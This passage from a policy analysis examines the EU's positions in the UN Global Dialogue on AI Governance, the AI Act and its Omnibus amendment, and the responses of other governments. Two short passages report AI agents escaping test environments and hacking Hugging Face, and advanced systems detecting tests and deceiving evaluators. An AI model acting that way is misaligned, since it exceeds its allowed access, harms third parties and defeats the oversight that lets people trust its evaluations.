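- AI holds great promise for development, but countries need to weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
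- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Few governments would object to any of these. The fourth is closest to the EU's procedural aims, because it calls for more coherence among existing initiatives. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official said on the second day that UN bodies had 623 initiatives to build AI capacity, and that only 87 of them involved more than one body.

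The EU's request for a record of disagreement is harder to assess. Tammsaar promised in Geneva that the Summary would reflect "both the convergence and the diversity of views". CADE and the UN Innovation Network describe only the convergence. Governments and other groups differed over capacity-building and safety, which would have been an obvious disagreement to record.

The sessions were only partly interactive. The thematic discussions began with a moderated panel, but states and stakeholders who wanted to speak afterwards had to sign up in advance. The programme described the final plenary, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", as a moderated exchange, but towards the end representatives of Chile, Russia, Romania, a university and a non-profit organisation gave statements in turn. The meeting overran, and López said she hoped there would be more time in future to hear all the speakers.

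Five civil society coalitions reached a similar verdict in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs' "careful stewardship" but found that opportunities for direct engagement between governments and other stakeholders "remained limited". They also thought women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. For the next meeting, they asked for visa help and at least two weeks' notice of panel changes.

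Stakeholders got some of the active roles the EU requested. Each thematic discussion was to have one co-chair from a government and one from outside government. The Dialogue's co-chairs had already proposed this arrangement in their draft, so the EU cannot take much credit for it. For example, Gabon's digital economy minister led the discussion on opportunities with a co-founder of the company Yellow.ai. But UN agencies coordinated that discussion, so the outside co-chair did not have full control of it. There were also 24 side events.

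The EU's hope for new partnerships, which others again shared, led to a more concrete result, the AI Partnership Hub. The co-chairs set it up as a voluntary platform where states and stakeholders submit existing projects. López said many participants had wanted "more than simple speeches".

The informal groups do not seem to have been set up. The closest equivalent was a meeting outside the official programme on 8 July, held at the UN's Geneva headquarters by the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, an Indian university centre. Both co-chairs attended. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), participants from academia, business and civil society then split into four groups that matched the thematic clusters. Their recurring requests included more transparency about how the Dialogue's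 agenda is set.

The Geneva meeting also produced no mechanism for tracking commitments. Viola did not ask for one in his July speech. He said success would depend on how clearly participants addressed the opportunities and challenges, and on their willingness to keep working together "in structured and transparent ways". The EU did not explain the change. It may have accepted that there was nothing to track without agreed principles.

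The new standard was much easier to meet, because almost any orderly meeting brings some clarity and the founding resolution had already guaranteed a second Dialogue. What governments do before they meet again is a better test of their willingness to continue.

### Preparing for May 2027

López told journalists in July that what happened between the two Dialogues would depend on the next co-chairs. Baerbock's successor appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea to the role on 16 October, more than three months after the Geneva meeting. The delay left little of the early momentum the EU had hoped to preserve.

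Williams and Cha have 199 days between their appointment and the opening in New York on 3 May, about seven weeks fewer than Tammsaar and López counted. The new co-chairs also have to lead the consultations on common understandings, a task their predecessors did not have. The UN's page on the second Dialogue has no programme or timetable for these consultations. The five civil society coalitions urged the new co-chairs to consult stakeholders at the Internet Governance Forum, which falls roughly halfway between the two Dialogues.

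The EU does not seem to have commented publicly on the second Dialogue since the appointments. Its members may struggle to agree on how ambitious the common understandings should be, because Denmark, Finland and Sweden wanted a Dialogue without negotiated outcomes.

There is a good case for their caution, because delegates who expect to bargain over a text may be less willing to admit failures or ask for advice in public, and the interactive sessions that the EU wants depend on this openness. The consultations are also for governments, and stakeholders only contribute views, so stakeholders could have a larger role in the thematic discussions than in deciding what governments agree on.

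However, the EU's April request for a follow-up mechanism only makes sense if governments first agree on something to follow up. Common understandings could provide the principles that were missing in Geneva. In this respect, the request was closer to the Group of 77's wish for clear outcomes than to the Nordic position.

The two aims are compatible if the co-chairs keep the consultations separate from the thematic discussions. López expects the Summary and the Panel's report to provide the basis for the common understandings. A short text based on the four areas of convergence would probably need little bargaining, but it would give the EU little to track. Specific human rights commitments would be more useful to track, but much harder for 193 governments to agree on.

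## What the EU wants the Dialogue to cover, and the place of the AI Act

On 14 May 2026, Barbotte addressed each of the four thematic clusters. Much of her text, the EEAS's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), is broad enough for almost any government to accept. Its most specific proposals are about safety and interoperability.

### The four clusters

The EU wanted the Dialogue to present responsible innovation as an opportunity as well as a risk to manage. Most of its remarks on opportunities and social effects were about sharing the gains. AI systems trained mainly on a few languages give less accurate and more expensive results to speakers of other languages. The EU wanted to discuss who controls data and computing power, and who profits from systems built on public data and shared knowledge. It also mentioned an AI observatory it is setting up to track effects on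 jobs and important sectors.

The EU proposed mapping the capacity-building programmes that the UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe already offer, and asking which have delivered results. It supported helping developing countries build "sovereign capacity across the full AI stack", from infrastructure to applications, but its statement included no offer of money. The Group of 77 was more direct in Geneva, where it asked for voluntary financing and technology transfer.

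The EU also used this cluster to raise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. It said existing frameworks, presumably including its own, did not yet adequately address accountability for agents or control over them. Events soon supported this concern. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel described in September how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

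On interoperability, the EU's main worry was regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to the countries with the weakest rules. It proposed a baseline of "shared binding principles and guardrails", drawn mainly from international human rights law. Human rights treaties already bind the states that have ratified them, so the baseline would mostly apply existing duties, such as those on privacy and discrimination, to AI. Because the treaties don't bind companies, each government would still have to write rules for its own AI industry.

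The EU's proposal on independent checks would change more in practice. The EU said trust "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone", and that outsiders should be able to audit AI systems, trace how developers built them and test whether they work as intended. It wanted the Dialogue to move towards shared audit methods, certification and ways of evaluating high-risk systems. With a common method, a regulator in Kenya could use an audit from Brazil even if the two countries had different laws.

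The Panel's findings in Geneva gave this proposal some support. One of the Panel's working groups said safety checks currently depend on developers' goodwill rather than rigorous outside audits, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. It also warned that advanced systems can now detect tests and deceive the people running them. Shared audit methods would therefore be of limited use until researchers find tests that such systems cannot cheat.

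The EU's own AI Act is also weaker on this point than its proposal. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance without an outside body.

### Why the EU wanted to separate human rights from oversight

In the fourth cluster, the EU called for the online protection of women and girls to be "an absolute priority" and for a separate response to harms to children and older people. It also wanted the Dialogue to discuss AI surveillance of journalists and human rights defenders.

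The EU had reservations about the cluster because it placed human rights on the same footing as transparency, accountability and human oversight. Human rights are legal obligations, and the EU regards the other three mainly as procedures and technical safeguards that help to enforce those obligations. For example, a police force could satisfy the themes of transparency and human oversight by publishing how its facial recognition works and having an officer review every match, but still violate people's rights by using the system to track peaceful protesters.

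Transparency and oversight are hard to separate from human rights in practice, because someone who cannot find out how a system reached a decision will struggle to prove discrimination. The EU acknowledged this when it called transparency and oversight a precondition for testing whether AI systems comply with human rights. The title it had suggested for the cluster in its statement of 8 April also combined the two subjects, with human rights first.

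### What the AI Act does

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those classed as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. For some other systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. For most, it imposes few or no new duties.

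Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) explains. An American or Chinese developer that wants European customers therefore has to comply, whatever happens at the UN.

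### Does the EU promote the Act at the UN?

The EU's statements on the Panel and the Dialogue give only limited support to the common claim that it uses the UN to promote the AI Act as a model for other countries. Of its seven common statements between August 2025 and July 2026, one names the Act. At the launch in September 2025, Braže said the EU was eager to share its experience of governing AI "through the AI Act and policy measures", but she did not ask anyone to adopt the law (Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States*, 2025).

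The EU did not name the AI Act in its two April statements, on 14 May, or in its questions to the Panel in June. In July, Viola spoke only of "uniform risk-based AI rules" and said the EU was ready to learn from others. The EEAS account of the Geneva week uses the same wording. The EU might have said more in its written submission, which is unpublished.

The Act's ideas appear more often than its name. In May the EU spoke of "high-risk AI systems", "systemic risks" and building on "existing binding frameworks". The first two are terms from the Act, and the third could cover both the Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. But risk-based regulation is no longer distinctively European. Cambodia and Lesotho also called for it in Geneva.

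In May the EU also said it would especially welcome contributions from countries and regional bodies that developed their approaches outside the EU and the OECD. It named the African Union's AI strategy and the governance frameworks of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. The EU would have little reason to invite these contributions if it wanted others to copy its law. It is promoting its general approach and mostly leaves the AI Act out of its argument.

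### The Digital Omnibus

The EU was also revising the Act during this period. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would simplify the Act and postpone some of the rules for high-risk AI systems that were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament wanted to go further and regulate products such as medical devices, toys and lifts mainly through the laws for their own sectors. According to the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), this had no support among member states. The Council presidency warned that the change would largely exempt these products from the high-risk rules and lead to "legal fragmentation", much the same problem the EU wants the Dialogue to address between countries.

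Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports.

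The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The amendment also bans certain AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe links the deepfake ban to a scandal involving Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

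Other parts of the Act remain in force. The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, according to CMS (2026). The National Law Review calls the Omnibus the first substantive amendment to the Act and warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause.

The delay makes the Act less useful as a reference for other governments. The high-risk rules, the part most relevant to the EU's proposals on audits and certification, will not yet apply when the Dialogue meets in May 2027 or when states review the Global Digital Compact that September. The EU will be able to explain how it wrote these rules, but not how well they work. Its call for independent checks on high-risk systems also came at an awkward time, a week after its negotiators had agreed to postpone its own rules for them.

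Governments now drafting AI laws may learn more from the amendment to the AI Act than from the original text. The EU found its original timetable unrealistic and took about eight months to propose and pass a correction. It also added a ban in response to a new harm.

### Is the EU exporting its rules?

Critics of EU regulation object that Europe exports its rules to countries that had no part in writing them. Large companies often find it cheaper to follow the EU's standards everywhere than to run separate versions of a product, a pattern that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". If the UN adopted compatible principles, countries with few regulators and few AI companies could face the costs of following rules designed for a rich market.

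Several governments expressed a similar concern in Geneva, without naming the EU. Indonesia's minister rejected a "one-size-fits-all approach" and asked for "capacity before compliance", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Costa Rica's minister said interoperability must not require every country to adopt the same laws.

The EU says compatible rules need not be identical. In May it accepted that different legal traditions, levels of development and values would lead to different choices, and asked only for a common baseline. Kenya's minister took almost the same position, saying interoperability was "not uniformity, but rather common baseline for safety". Some developing countries also see advantages in harmonisation. Rwanda's minister said African entrepreneurs find it hard to expand when every market has a different rulebook.

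The AI Act's reach beyond Europe is less unusual than critics suggest. Zambia, speaking for a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building, said developers should comply with the laws of the countries where people use their technology. The Act applies to foreign companies on much the same principle.

The EU's reply is less convincing on regulatory arbitrage. The baseline would stop companies from seeking out weak rules only if it were high enough to rule out some of the choices the EU says countries may make. The EU has not said how high the baseline should be, and one drawn only from human rights law would leave many technical questions open.

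### Viola's speech in Geneva

Viola spoke on 7 July, eight days after the Council adopted the Omnibus, and did not mention the delay. His speech was at least as much about investment as about rules. He described plans to upgrade Europe's public supercomputers into "AI Factories and AI Gigafactories" and to expand computing capacity through a new law, the Cloud and AI Development Act. He also promoted an "AI-first approach", in which companies build AI into their production processes.

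He then set these benefits against the risks. AI can teach children useful skills, but people can also use it to manipulate and exploit them. It can help run power grids, but it can also help attackers find weaknesses in them. The EU's written text adds that AI consumes growing amounts of energy and water, and that generative AI threatens to replace the artists and journalists whose work it uses, so far without adequate payment. Viola left out these last points when he spoke.

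He used trust to connect the two halves of the speech. The written version states that there is "no innovation in AI without adoption, and no adoption without trust in the technology". On this view, safety rules help the AI industry because people avoid products they do not trust. This argument suits a government that wants both regulation and growth, but he gave no evidence for it in the speech. People also adopt technologies they distrust, especially when their employer or school chooses for them.

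### What member states said in Geneva

Ministers and leaders from EU countries also spoke for their own governments. The table summarises seven of their speeches, using the UN's automatic transcripts.

| Country | Main subjects | On rules |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Trust, AI in schools, cybersecurity | Interoperable rules and cooperation among democratic partners |
| France | Children, languages, disinformation, environment, open-source models | Governance centred on UN institutions |
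| Germany | Safety and security by design | Build on OECD, UNESCO and ITU work |
| Luxembourg | Trust, cultural and linguistic diversity | Binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short |
| Poland | AI in healthcare and public administration | Standards and transparency |
| Portugal | AI in government, a Portuguese language model | Carry out existing commitments; coordinate the UN, OECD and EU |
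| Spain | Digital rights, competitiveness | Independent evaluation and shared standards; names the AI Act |

Luxembourg went furthest on international law. Frieden said states must be prepared to establish binding rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. His example was military AI, which is outside the Dialogue's mandate, so it is unclear how far he would apply binding rules to civilian systems. According to Chronicle.lu, its Ministry of State mentioned only a regulatory framework based on multilateralism.

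Spain came closest to promoting the AI Act. Its digital minister, Óscar López, presented it as the first comprehensive AI law and linked it to Spain's presidency of the Council. Negotiators reached a political deal on the Act during that presidency, in December 2023, but the EU did not formally adopt it until 2024. López said the EU had just "corrected and expanded" the Act to ban sexual deepfakes and protect minors, but he did not mention the postponed rules. He also spoke of defending human rights against "techno-fascism", far sharper language than the common EU statements used.

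Germany aligned itself with the EU statement. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems, which would be a practical step towards the independent checks the EU had proposed in May. France's minister, Anne Le Hénanff, listed five priorities, starting with the protection of children. Portugal's Gonçalo Matias was more interested in using AI than in regulating it, and said governments should become "responsible adopters". He mentioned a joint project with Spain for one of the European AI gigafactories.

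The speeches are compatible with one another and with the EU's common position, but their priorities differ. These differences help explain why the common position covers so many subjects and is vague about which rules should be binding.

### The United States and António Costa's call for global rules

The United States rejects much of what the EU wants from the UN. On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue was launched, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that the US government considered the UN the wrong venue and argued that countries should keep control of their own AI policies. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that Kratsios added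 an economic objection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold back the benefits of AI.

The US position leaves room for some cooperation. In June a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, said the United States was still talking with allies about how to coordinate responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The US representative at the Geneva meeting emphasised the benefits of widespread AI adoption, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

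The US objection is weak as a criticism of the Dialogue in its current form, because the Dialogue cannot regulate anyone, but it is stronger as a warning about what the Dialogue might become. On 23 September 2026, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the NYU Center on International Cooperation reported.

The next day, the European Council released a speech that shows why he might worry. In it, António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings, told the General Assembly that AI governance should be "accountable, transparent and regulated". He called for global rules and said a few large companies could not be left to regulate the industry. He also said the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, including through the Compact and the Dialogue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global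 AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

This went beyond both the Dialogue's mandate and Viola's July speech, which asked for cooperation and shared principles but not global rules. Costa may have meant that the Dialogue should do preparatory work for other bodies to set standards, but the reported remarks do not explain how it would do so.

Costa was closer to China than to the United States on the UN's role. China's minister had told the Geneva meeting that his country supported the UN as the "primary channel" for global AI governance. But China's three proposals, which covered equal rights to develop AI, open-source cooperation and governance based on broad consensus, did not mention the human rights baseline that the EU wants.

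In the same speech, Costa presented a new group, Partners for Multilateralism, which the EU has launched with Australia, Barbados, Brazil, Canada, India and Kenya. It is open to other countries and is meant to support the UN's work, though it covers much more than AI.
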